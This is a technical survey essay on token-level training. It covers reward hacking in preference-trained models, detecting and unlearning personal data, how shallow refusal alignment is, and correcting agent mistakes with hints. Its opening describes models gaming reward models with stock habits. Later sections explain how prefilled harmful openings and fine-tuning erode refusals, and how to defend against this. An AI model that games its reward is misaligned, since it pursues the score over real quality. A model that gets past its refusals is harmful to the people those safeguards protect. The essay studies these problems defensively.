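The best evidence of displacement comes from training on rewards for whole responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to write counselling replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. When they trained the model on fiction with a different reward model, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic".

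They then built about 15,000 training pairs from the habits they had found in the counselling replies, retrained the reward model on them and started again. The quality of the replies, measured by a separate benchmark, still rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. Correcting the known habits had mostly replaced them with different ones. One would expect a similar result if OpenAI had banned goblins but kept the reward that encouraged them.

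Baldo and colleagues had more success when they kept updating the list during training. Every five steps, a second language model read a sample of responses and looked for new habits that the reward seemed to favour. A judge lowered the reward of any response that showed one. Over 200 training steps on counselling, this produced 20 penalties, and the final benchmark score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without them. The penalties applied to whole responses, so the experiment doesn't show how well token-level penalties would keep up with new habits. But a fixed list of banned words would have missed most of those habits, because they became common only after training began.

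## Can leaks of personal data be corrected token by token?

A language model can violate someone's privacy in three ways. It can recite an identifier, such as a phone number, that it memorised in training. It can repeat private information from its context, such as a patient's test result, to the wrong person. Or it can work out something that nobody wrote down, such as the city where an anonymous writer lives.

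A reader can mark a recited number or a repeated test result, but the same test result is a proper answer when the patient asks and a leak when the patient's employer does. When a model infers which city a writer lives in, there is no comparable span to mark, because the clues are ordinary remarks spread over the writer's text. A reader could mark the city's name if the model writes it, but the model could also use the inference without writing it, for example to choose which advertisement to show.

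### How well detectors find personal data

Newer detectors of personal data also use the surrounding text, unlike pattern searches. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a token classifier small enough to run on a laptop. It looks for private names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates and account numbers, and for secrets such as passwords. OpenAI built it from a language model by replacing the output layer, which predicts the next token, with one that labels every token in the text.

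Each type of data has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of a span, or as the whole span. Choosing the most probable label for each token separately could leave gaps within a span. Suppose "555-0142" splits into "555", "-" and "0142". The filter gives "555" a 0.9 probability of beginning a phone number and "0142" a 0.9 probability of ending one, but gives the hyphen only a 0.4 probability of being inside a number and 0.6 of being harmless. A decoder instead compares whole sequences of labels and allows only complete spans. Marking all three tokens scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.32, while treating all three as harmless scores at most 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.006. Users can adjust the decoder to mark more or less text.

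On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark, 94% of the tokens the filter marked were private (precision), and it marked 98% of the private tokens (recall). De Bourcy and colleagues also ran a harder test on short English examples, some with only the private value and others with a clue before it, such as "This is my home landline number".

| Type | Precision with clue | Recall with clue | Precision without | Recall without |
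|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 97.5% | 100% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| Name | 91.2% | 99.4% | 78.2% | 88.5% |
| Account number | 89.4% | 100% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Web address | 85.5% | 94.2% | 61.8% | 83.5% |
| Phone number | 99.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% | 31.8% |
| Date | 100% | 89.4% | 100% | 22.0% |
| Password or other secret | 98.7% | 70.8% | 100% | 36.1% |
| Postal address | 98.9% | 41.4% | 82.1% | 21.4% |

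An email address is recognisable by itself, but a string of digits could be almost anything without context. When a user explained early in a long conversation what a later number would mean, recall fell as the distance between the explanation and the number grew.

Scores also depend heavily on what a benchmark counts as private. In one collection of medical and legal questions, only information about the person asking counted, and the filter's precision was 41%. Fine-tuning the filter on a tenth of that collection's training data brought both precision and recall to 96%. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, tested the filter on PIIBench, which has 82 types of personal information. The filter found only 21% of the private text, presumably in part because it wasn't built to find types such as employers. A classifier trained for PIIBench found 79%, and both had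 a precision of 78%.

Before using such a detector as a grader, a developer should therefore label some examples according to the assistant's own rules. OpenAI has fine-tuned an internal version to separate private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence. The plumbing firm's assistant would need the same distinction for phone numbers.

### Keeping private values out of training

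Surprise Masking, the method that Tyagi and colleagues propose, doesn't need a list of types. It relies on the fact that a password or an account number is hard to predict for a model that has never seen it. A reference model, which must not have trained on the private data, reads each training example and computes the probability of every token. The program then averages the surprise over short windows of n tokens:

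surprise = −(1 / n) × Σ ln p(token | text before it)

The program selects any window whose surprise reaches a threshold. In the main experiment, windows were four tokens long, and the program masked a token only if it lay in four selected windows.

Suppose ordinary code contains a four-token password. Each password token has a probability of 0.001 and each code token 0.5, so their surprises are 6.9 and 0.7. A window with one password token averages 2.2 and a window with none averages 0.7, so a threshold of 2 selects every window that touches the password. Masking all the tokens in those windows would also remove three code tokens on each side of the password. But each of those code tokens is also in at least one window that contains no password tokens, so the rule of four windows masks only the four password tokens.

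The program then masks every other copy of the same string in that person's records, because a value is much easier to predict the second time it appears in a file. The masking applies only to the loss, so the private value stays in the context.

Tyagi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to use a programming library released after its original training. The training set contained 11,250 conversations with 100 synthetic private values, each repeated in 100 conversations. The reference was the model before fine-tuning. To measure leakage, they gave the fine-tuned model about the first three-quarters of each value and sampled 128 completions. They counted a value as leaked if any completion came close to the missing part.

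| Training | Values leaked | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 66.3% | 60.6% |
| Surprise Masking | 2.3% | 66.9% |
| Discarding every example with a masked token | 2.0% | 28.0% |

Surprise Masking stopped all leaks of usernames, file paths and passwords, and reduced leaks of account numbers from 86.7% to 9.3%. The apparent gain in tasks solved is probably noise, but there is no sign of a loss. Discarding whole examples prevented leaks as well as Surprise Masking did, but left only 293 conversations to learn from. Masking the same number of tokens at random didn't help, and Privacy Filter's masks did little to reduce leaks.

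The mask has to cover nearly all of the private text. At the setting in the table, it covered 98% of the private tokens in the training data. At a weaker setting it covered 59%, and a third of the values still leaked.

Surprise Masking suits code because private strings there are hard to predict. In ordinary prose, a private name may be quite predictable, while a useful technical term may be surprising. On PIIBench, the method had an F1 of only 0.28, compared with 0.33 for Privacy Filter and 0.79 for the classifier trained on that benchmark. It also can't find a number that the reference model has memorised, since that number is no longer surprising.

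### Removing a number the model already knows

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, tried to make models forget phone numbers and addresses by penalising a single token in each. To choose the token, they calculated a "memorization factor" from the model's loss H at each position k:

D = (Hₖ − Hₖ₊₁) / Hₖ

D is high at a token that is hard to predict but makes the next one easy to predict. If a model gives one digit a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.95, the losses are 0.69 and 0.05, and D at the first digit is 0.93. In the number (713) 853-6247, the method chose the "8" after the area code. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for memorised numbers, in which a penalty hardly changed the later digits.

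Training applies negative likelihood to the chosen token, then teaches the model a false number or address for the same person. Kuo and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning it on emails from the energy company Enron. Their risk score runs from 0 to 100, gives partial credit for near matches and averages the results of three kinds of extraction attempt. They measured general damage to the model by perplexity (lower is better).

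| Training | Phone: risk | Phone: perplexity | Address: risk | Address: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 16.2 | 60.8 | 16.2 |
| Penalty on the whole item | 0.0 | over 300 billion | 2.9 | infinite |
| Penalty on one token | 0.0 | 297.8 | 2.9 | infinite |
| False item only | 21.7 | 14.6 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Whole item, then false item | 0.2 | 16.3 | 6.7 | 33.6 |
| One token, then false item | 0.0 | 16.0 | 7.3 | 19.5 |

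Penalising only one token was not enough to protect the model. Most of the recovery came from training on the false item, and after that training, penalising one token or all of them made little difference for phone numbers. For addresses, penalising one token caused considerably less damage at about the same risk. Addresses contain many ordinary words, and Kuo and colleagues point out that penalising "City" in "New York City" would harm a common phrase.

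The choice of token mattered too. When they always penalised the first token of the phone number, the risk was 26.7 instead of zero.

Protecting phone numbers did not visibly reduce the quality of the emails that Llama 2 wrote, which GPT-4o rated 5.2 out of 10, compared with 5.0 before. Protecting addresses lowered the rating to 3.6. Training on false addresses without the extra penalty kept the rating at 5.1 with only slightly more risk, so the penalty may not be worth the loss of quality for addresses.

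A false number also creates a new problem if the model gives it to users, since it might belong to someone else. The plumbing firm's office line would be a better replacement.

Other researchers have looked for ways to choose the tokens automatically. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) compares the predictions of two assistant models, for example one trained on all the data and one trained only on the part to be kept. A token that only the first predicts well is probably specific to the data to be removed. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) instead learns a weight for each token during unlearning, on the theory that a model can forget a specific fact with little damage to other text, but not structural words. In tests on fictitious authors and hazardous knowledge, *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) found that methods confined to selected tokens consistently removed more than their whole-sequence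 versions and did less harm to general ability.

A low risk score doesn't prove that the information is gone. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, the risk score for addresses was 12.1 when they reworded the questions and about 5 with the other two kinds of attempt. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that existing methods often hide private data in a model instead of erasing it. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Tokens Remember* that removal can also fail when the same text is divided into tokens differently. This matters most for models with public weights, because the developer can't control how people run them. Keeping the data out of training is much safer where that is still possible.

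### When it depends on who is asking

Personal data can't be removed when the assistant needs it for its work. A clinic's assistant must be able to give a test result to the patient but must not give it to the patient's employer. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, holds that the norms of a situation determine whether sharing information is appropriate. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another tried to get it. The models shared the information both with people who were entitled to it and with people who weren't.

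The span that leaks personal data is usually easy to find. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) tested whether models repeat personal data from their context and found that, when they did, they always wrote out the complete identifier. Deciding whether to mark the span is harder. A grader cannot determine from the response alone whether "The result is positive" is a leak. It also needs the identity of the person who asked and the clinic's rules on sharing results.

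Even people disagree about which information in a document is private. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to black out private information in documents such as emails and medical records. They removed 89% of the items that the benchmark treats as private in every setting, but only 48% of those that depend on context. Some people removed almost all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any, so the benchmark doesn't require a detector to remove them. On its scale from 0 to 1, Privacy Filter scored 0.58 and frontier language models with editing tools averaged 0.71. On the documents that people had also edited, the frontier models scored 0.81 and the people 0.77. But the benchmark supplies no user request, so it doesn't test whether a model can distinguish a patient's request from an employer's.

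Token-level training could in principle teach a model to share results with patients but not with their employers, because every token's probability depends on the context. The training data would have to include both cases, since a model trained only on leaks to employers might learn to withhold results from patients as well.

Current methods mostly train models to judge what to disclose, rather than marking the tokens that leak personal data. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about what a task requires them to disclose. Using only about 700 synthetic examples, they substantially reduced improper disclosures while maintaining task performance. *PrivAct* (2026) uses a reward based on the fraction of private information that leaks in the final response. The reward counts helpfulness only if the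 response leaks nothing, because otherwise a model could increase its reward by leaking a little information to give a more useful answer.

Simple instructions can also prevent many leaks. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) measured how often models repeated personal data in their written reasoning. For Microsoft's Phi-4, fine-tuning reduced the leakage rate from 12.1% to 1.3%, and a better prompt reduced it to 2.5%.

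### Attributes that nobody wrote down

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an anonymous commenter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre. The comment contains no address or place name for a detector to find.

Staab and colleagues measured how often this works by collecting comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelling personal attributes by hand, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels. It guessed location correctly 86% of the time, and about 55% of the time after a commercial tool had removed every place name and other identifying detail it could detect. Across the attributes tested, removing these details lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points where the text almost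 stated the answer, but by only 8 points in the cases that people found hardest. Larger Llama models guessed better than smaller ones, so the much stronger models of 2026 are probably better still.

A few such attributes can be enough to identify someone. Staab and colleagues cite an earlier finding that location, gender and date of birth single out half of the US population. *Surprise Masking* reports a newer test of this risk on 200 biographical transcripts. After Privacy Filter had masked the spans it found, a language model could still identify 52% of the people. Rewriting the whole transcript reduced that share to 5–7%, but changed much more of the wording.

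Making descriptions of people less identifying doesn't necessarily reduce leaks of names and other direct identifiers. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) optimised prompts for rewriting users' questions to keep answers useful and make descriptions fit more people. Leaks of direct identifiers fell with one small Llama model but rose with Qwen models.

Some identifying patterns consist of tokens that a program can mask. Tyagi and colleagues created ten synthetic programmers, each with a habit such as ending every Python statement with a semicolon. After ordinary fine-tuning on their code, the model reproduced the habits in 24% of tasks. Privacy Filter made no difference, since a semicolon is not personal data, but Surprise Masking reduced the rate to 1.3% without making the model worse at programming. Masking would not work on the hook turn remark, because it is part of what the commenter wanted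 to say.

Removing everything that gives a secret away therefore tends to remove harmless content too. Tyagi and colleagues measured this on documents with a policy about what may be disclosed. When GPT-5.5 rewrote them cautiously, it removed 93% of the prohibited information but kept only 50% of the permitted information. A lighter rewrite removed 77% of the prohibited information and kept 70% of the permitted information.

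## How much of refusing harmful requests rests on a few tokens?

In refusals, the recognisable tokens are ones a developer wants to keep. When a user asks for help with a burglary, a safety-trained model usually begins with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and the rest of the response follows from it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested two such models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 1.1 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. If safety depends mainly on these few words, a developer may be able to preserve it by protecting them, but anything that changes them could also make the model unsafe.

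### What safety training changed

Qi and colleagues compared each model with its base model, which has the same pretraining but no safety training. They took a harmful answer to each request, ran both models over the same text and measured how far apart their predictions were at each position k:

Dₖ = KL(p_safe(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁))

Here x is the request and y is the harmful answer. D, averaged over all the answers, was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Safety training had changed how the models began a response, but once a harmful answer had begun, their predictions were close to those of the base models.

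Such training can still look successful, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training lowers the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely even if the other probabilities stay the same.

The opening words of a response also have a strong effect without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had presumably learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

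Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example responses don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so the grader has almost nothing to penalise.

### Training a model to recover

Their remedy was to supply the missing examples. Each one combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r:

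loss = −ln P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

In half the examples k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100, so the response breaks off partway through a harmful answer and continues with "I cannot fulfill your request". Training masks the harmful words, so the model learns to stop a harmful answer without learning to write one. Qi and colleagues used 256 such sets of request, answer and refusal. To keep the model useful, they gave 80% of the training weight to harmless requests paired with its own earlier answers.

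With five tokens of a harmful answer already in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases before the new training and 2.8% after it. With 40 tokens in place, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The harmful-answer tests all stayed within the 100 tokens that the training covered, so they don't show whether the model would recover beyond that point.

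### Why later tokens change less

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why most of the training signal falls on the opening of a refusal. Training hardly changes a token that the model already considers likely, and the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun.

Their proof assumes that later tokens have a probability close to 1. In two Llama base models, the average probability did rise sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. At 0.5, training still pushes on a token's raw score with half the maximum strength. The proof also concerns the later tokens of refusals, whereas Qi and colleagues measured predictions within harmful answers. Within harmful answers, the lack of training examples that switch to a refusal probably matters at least as much.

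In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined which of the base model's preferences remain at later positions. They call a token "base-favored" if the base model gives it a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 after the fifteenth. In harmless contexts, the counts were about 30 and 25. Most of these tokens were line breaks, brackets, quotation marks and the marker that ends a response, rather than harmful words.

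The count is a doubtful measure of unfinished training. Probabilities add up to 1, so whenever training makes some tokens more likely, it must make others less likely than they were in the base model. The comparison also paired the base model of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety. The fall in KL divergence from about 1.8 at the start to 0.5 later is clearer evidence that training changed the later positions less.

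Their repair nevertheless worked well on most models. It trains the model towards a teacher whose raw scores exaggerate the effect of safety training:

teacher = 1.2 × safety-trained score − 0.2 × base score

A second term penalises the squared raw scores of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly over the safety-trained one. In tests where a response had already begun badly, the share of harmful responses fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 85.9% to 44.3%. Scores on a general-knowledge exam stayed within a point of their original values.

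Other recent training methods also affect later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that its staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses at positions 20 to 100 by an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. A model that wrote gibberish would also diverge greatly from its base model, so *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports divergence on both harmful and general requests. It stayed high throughout responses to harmful requests and very low on general ones.

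### How fine-tuning erodes refusals

Many companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, and even harmless data can weaken its refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although Gemma's barely changed (1.8% to 2.0%). Harmful examples do far more damage; six training steps on them raised Llama's rate to 87.9%.

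The opening is again the part that changes most, because a safety-trained model gives a low probability to the first words of a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues therefore limited how far the opening could move. Their loss multiplies the ordinary push on each token by a weight:

w = 2 / (1 + (p / p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the token's original probability and p its current one. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more likely. β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, the push has 48% of its normal strength at the first position, 2% at the next four and 89% after that.

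After fine-tuning on harmful examples, this version of Llama gave harmful responses in 4.6% of cases, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data were the conversation summaries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries it wrote were nearly as good. On school mathematics, accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

Later studies found a larger loss in performance. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same constraint on Qwen2.5-7B and reported a mathematics score of 56.0%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The score may have fallen because the first words of a solution matter for the mathematics too. A fixed window of five tokens also offers little protection when the harmful part of a training example comes later.

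### Choosing tokens instead of positions

TOSS, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, introduced, decides token by token what to leave out of the loss. Li and colleagues first checked where fine-tuning moves a model towards an unsafe one. They fine-tuned one copy on the customer's data and another on harmful data, then computed for each token:

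shift = KL(customer's model, original model) − KL(customer's model, harmful model)

The largest shifts were at the first few tokens, but clear shifts also appeared in the middle and towards the end of responses. Some of these tokens were words such as "crime", and others looked innocuous. Masking the first five tokens of every response made the model safer but less useful.

TOSS therefore uses two reference models, one trained on harmful answers and one on good examples of the task:

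score = ln p_harmful(token) − ln p_task(token)

A token with a probability of 0.4 under the harmful model and 0.05 under the task model scores ln 8, or about 2.1. A token that has the same probability under both models scores 0. TOSS masks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in the entire dataset. Masking the top 10% in each example worked less well, because harmful examples contain far more of the tokens that need masking.

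Li and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model that had gone through standard fine-tuning, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. On harmful requests, TOSS won 87.5% of comparisons for Llama-3-8B and 69.9% for Llama-2-7B, while SEAL, which discards whole examples, won 68.8% and 50.3%. On ordinary requests, TOSS won 68.4% and 57.3%.

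These results are preferences between two responses, so they don't measure how often the TOSS models still gave harmful responses. Discarding tokens at random also had a 65.0% win rate on harmful requests with Llama-3-8B, though only 49.2% with Llama-2-7B. Part of the gain on Llama-3-8B may depend little on which tokens TOSS chose.

### Judging a response as it unfolds

STAR-DSS, the method in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), relies on a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guard reads each training response in growing pieces and gives a probability V that the text so far is safe. In one example, a response refused, then made a harmful suggestion, then refused again, and V rose, fell and rose with it. Each token in the newest piece has the loss:

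loss = V × (−ln p(token)) + (1 − V) × λ × KL(p ‖ p₀)

If V is near 1, the model learns the token as usual. If V is near 0, training keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model, p₀, and λ sets how strongly. Unlike masking, this resists changes that training at other positions might cause at unsafe ones.

The main tests used Llama-3.2-1B. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, 4.9% of its responses to the 330 requests were safe. The share was 72.1% with STAR-DSS, 56.4% when the guard was used to discard whole examples, and 35.8% with the constraint on the first five tokens. In another test, where most of the training data was school mathematics, STAR-DSS scored 86.1% on safety and 35.1% on mathematics, while the five-token constraint scored 44.6% and 8.0%.

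The paper also proves an upper limit on harm:

harm rate ≤ original harm rate + √(2ε) + guard's worst-case miss rate

Here ε is the KL divergence from the original model over a whole response. A harm rate can't exceed 1, so the limit excludes nothing once ε reaches 0.5. In the earlier example, 294 harmless tokens that each moved by 0.01 already added up to 2.9. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the method than the proof is.

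### Protecting the refusal words

PACT, the method of Wang and colleagues, starts from the vocabulary. They ran a safety-trained Qwen model and its base model over safe responses to harmful requests and averaged the difference in probability for every token:

d(v) = average of [p_safe(v) − p_base(v)]

The "safety tokens" are the 50 tokens with the largest d. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and a comma. Adding 5 to the raw scores of all 50 in the base model lowered its rate of harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to 50 random tokens left the rate at 35.0%. Boosting the safety tokens is evidently enough to start a refusal. Blocking them entirely raised the rate only to 41.5%, but a base model refuses few requests to begin with.

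During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty, with a weight of 3, that holds the model to this target over the safety tokens:

q(v) = p₀(v) × d(v) / (sum of p₀ × d over all safety tokens)

Suppose the original model gives "cannot" and "or" equal probability, and d is four times as large for "cannot". The target probabilities are then 0.8 for "cannot" and 0.2 for "or", so PACT gives more weight to the strongest refusal words than the original model did.

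The original model's predictions are a less reliable guide when it is reading a harmful answer in the training text. PACT therefore mixes them with its predictions for the same response without the user's request. This mattered more than the choice of tokens in a test with news articles as the main training data. With a penalty on the whole vocabulary, 73.0% of responses on a standard benchmark were harmful. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens gave 69.0%, weighting them by d gave 51.5%, and adding the predictions without the request gave 10.5%. The final version, which fades out those predictions later in the response, gave 13.5%.

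Safety token regularization is simpler still. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, chose "I", "cannot" and "can't" from typical refusals and penalised any change in their raw scores:

loss = −ln p(token) + λ × Σ (original score − new score)²

The loss sums over the chosen words and applies at every position. Bach and Tran fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Ordinary training raised the rate of harmful responses from zero to 31.7%, but the rate stayed at zero when the researchers protected only the word "I". With Llama-3, the rate was 14.5% after ordinary training and 1.5% when they protected "I".

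The table compares four methods using results from different tests. None of the four papers tests any of the other three methods.

| Method | Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses: ordinary, protected | Usefulness: ordinary, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOSS | Llama-3-8B | 80% ordinary, 20% harmful | Protected model preferred in 87.5% | Protected model preferred in 68.4% |
| STAR-DSS | Llama-3.2-1B | All harmful | 95.2%, 27.9% | 47.2%, 47.3% (general knowledge) |
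| PACT | Qwen2.5-7B | 90% mathematics, 10% harmful | 94.5%, 29.5% | 81.7%, 80.9% (mathematics) |
| PACT | Llama-3.1-8B | 90% mathematics, 10% harmful | 87.0%, 0.0% | 75.6%, 75.8% (mathematics) |
| Safety token regularization | Llama-2-7B | Ordinary instructions | 31.7%, 0.0% | 50.8%, 67.5% (common sense, after separate training) |

The gain in the last row is large mostly because ordinary fine-tuning did so badly in that setting. With fewer trainable weights, the two scores were 66.8% and 67.8%.

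### A few words at the start, harmful signals throughout

PACT ties safety to about 50 words, while TOSS finds harmful signals throughout the training text. Both can be right. The opening of a response determines whether the model refuses or complies, but the same weights produce every token, so training on much later tokens can also weaken that opening. Masking the first five tokens of the training data therefore isn't enough to preserve refusals.

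Protecting three words by holding their raw scores constant doesn't hold their probabilities constant. If "I" starts at 0.9 and "Here" at 0.1, raising the score of "Here" by 4 lowers the probability of "I" to 0.14, and the method doesn't penalize this change. The method probably works in part by restricting the activations from which the model computes all its scores. Consistent with this, Bach and Tran found that protecting randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer. Staying close to the original model may matter as much as keeping particular words.

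### Judgement or habit

A model could say "I cannot" without being good at recognising harm. For example, it might refuse to explain "how to kill the lights in my room". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for recognising harm and refusing inside Llama and Qwen models. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and called the difference a "harmfulness direction". They found a "refusal direction" in the same way, by comparing refused and accepted requests.

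Researchers tested the harmfulness and refusal directions separately by following harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if it now considered the request harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to produce negative replies without changing whether the model judges the request harmful.

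Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harmful examples. The models began to accept harmful requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed. Protecting the refusal words may therefore be a sensible repair, at least for this narrow kind of fine-tuning, because the models still recognise the harm that should trigger a refusal.

Other studies also find that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the signal for harm is in the middle layers and the change that produces a refusal is mainly in the late layers. The two have almost unrelated directions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm became clearer as a harmful response went on, so a model that continues such a response may still have the information it needs to stop.

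Refusals may also draw on only a small part of a model's moral judgement. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs, using OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. About three-quarters of what drove its refusals lay outside the activations that represent moral content. An intervention that removed the refusals left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged. Refusals in Llama, however, appeared to use moral content more broadly.

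Explicit reasoning about safety doesn't guarantee a refusal. Before Bach and colleagues repaired Qwen3-8B, they found 145 responses in which it discussed whether a request was safe after a bad start, and 136 of them were still harmful. After the repair, 196 of 231 such responses were safe. The repair seems to have strengthened the connection between the model's reasoning and its responses.

The main results for the four defences don't show how much judgement they preserve, because the tests used harmful requests and ordinary tasks such as mathematics. A model that refused anything with a dangerous-sounding word could do well on both. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a better test. *ShallowDefend* (2026) addresses judgement more directly by training a model to write an assessment of the conversation and then an explicit decision before it responds. Training still mostly changes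 a small part of the output, but that part now contains the assessment and the decision instead of a stock apology.

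## What if the mistake was made before the place where it shows?

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. If one call names a tool that doesn't exist, as in Cursor's example, the agent may still finish the job, so the mistake has very little effect on the final reward. If the run succeeds, training on its single score even makes the bad call more likely.

An error message can also arrive long after the mistake that caused it. A travel-booking agent might misread "the 3rd" as "the 23rd" in its second turn (a turn is one message from the agent, usually some reasoning followed by a tool call). It may then search, compare prices and fill in forms for another twenty turns before a hotel rejects the booking. Every call in between was reasonable given the wrong date, so correcting only the rejected call would teach the model very little about reading dates.

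### Training with a hint

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used self-distillation with a hint. Distillation trains one model to match the probabilities of another, usually a stronger one. In self-distillation, both sets of probabilities come from the same model, and only the context differs. The method has four steps:

1. Find the turn that should have gone differently.
2. Write a short hint and insert it into the context at that turn. For the missing tool, the hint is a reminder with a list of the available tools.
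3. Compute the model's probabilities for that turn with the hint in place.
4. Train the model without the hint towards those probabilities, on that turn only.

Suppose the agent called "search_code", which doesn't exist. Without the hint, the model gives "search_code" a probability of 0.7, "grep" 0.2 and "read_file" 0.1. With the hint, these become 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. If the loss is the forward KL divergence, one training step of size 1 changes the raw scores by −0.65, +0.60 and +0.05, and the probabilities without the hint become 0.44, 0.44 and 0.13.

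Targeted Negative Training would have removed "search_code" and kept "grep" twice as likely as "read_file". The hint makes "grep" more than five times as likely, because the model can use the list of tools to identify the one that suits the task. A hint can therefore supply a correction, which a grader that only marks faults can't do.

Cursor kept the ordinary reward for the complete run and added the hint loss to it. It used hints for coding style and communication as well as tool errors. However, the post describing the method doesn't compare the results with those of the same training without hints (an ablation), so nobody outside the company can tell how much the hints contributed.

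### Applying the hint to a whole response

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a related method called SDPO, which doesn't choose a turn at all. After a failed attempt at a programming problem, SDPO puts feedback into the context. The feedback can be an error message, a failed test or a successful attempt at the same problem. The model then recomputes the probability of every token in its original attempt, and each possible token gets its own advantage:

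advantage = ln [p(token, with feedback) / p(token, without feedback)]

In the tool example, the advantages are −2.6 for "search_code", +1.4 for "grep" and +0.4 for "read_file". A token that the feedback doesn't affect has an advantage of zero, so in principle the feedback is enough to locate the mistake. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The probabilities changed only at the few tokens where the mistake was.

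On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated attempts. When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gets no signal, but SDPO can still learn from the feedback. However, each attempt was a single response, so the mistake had to be located in far less text than a long agent run would contain.

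### Choosing the turns

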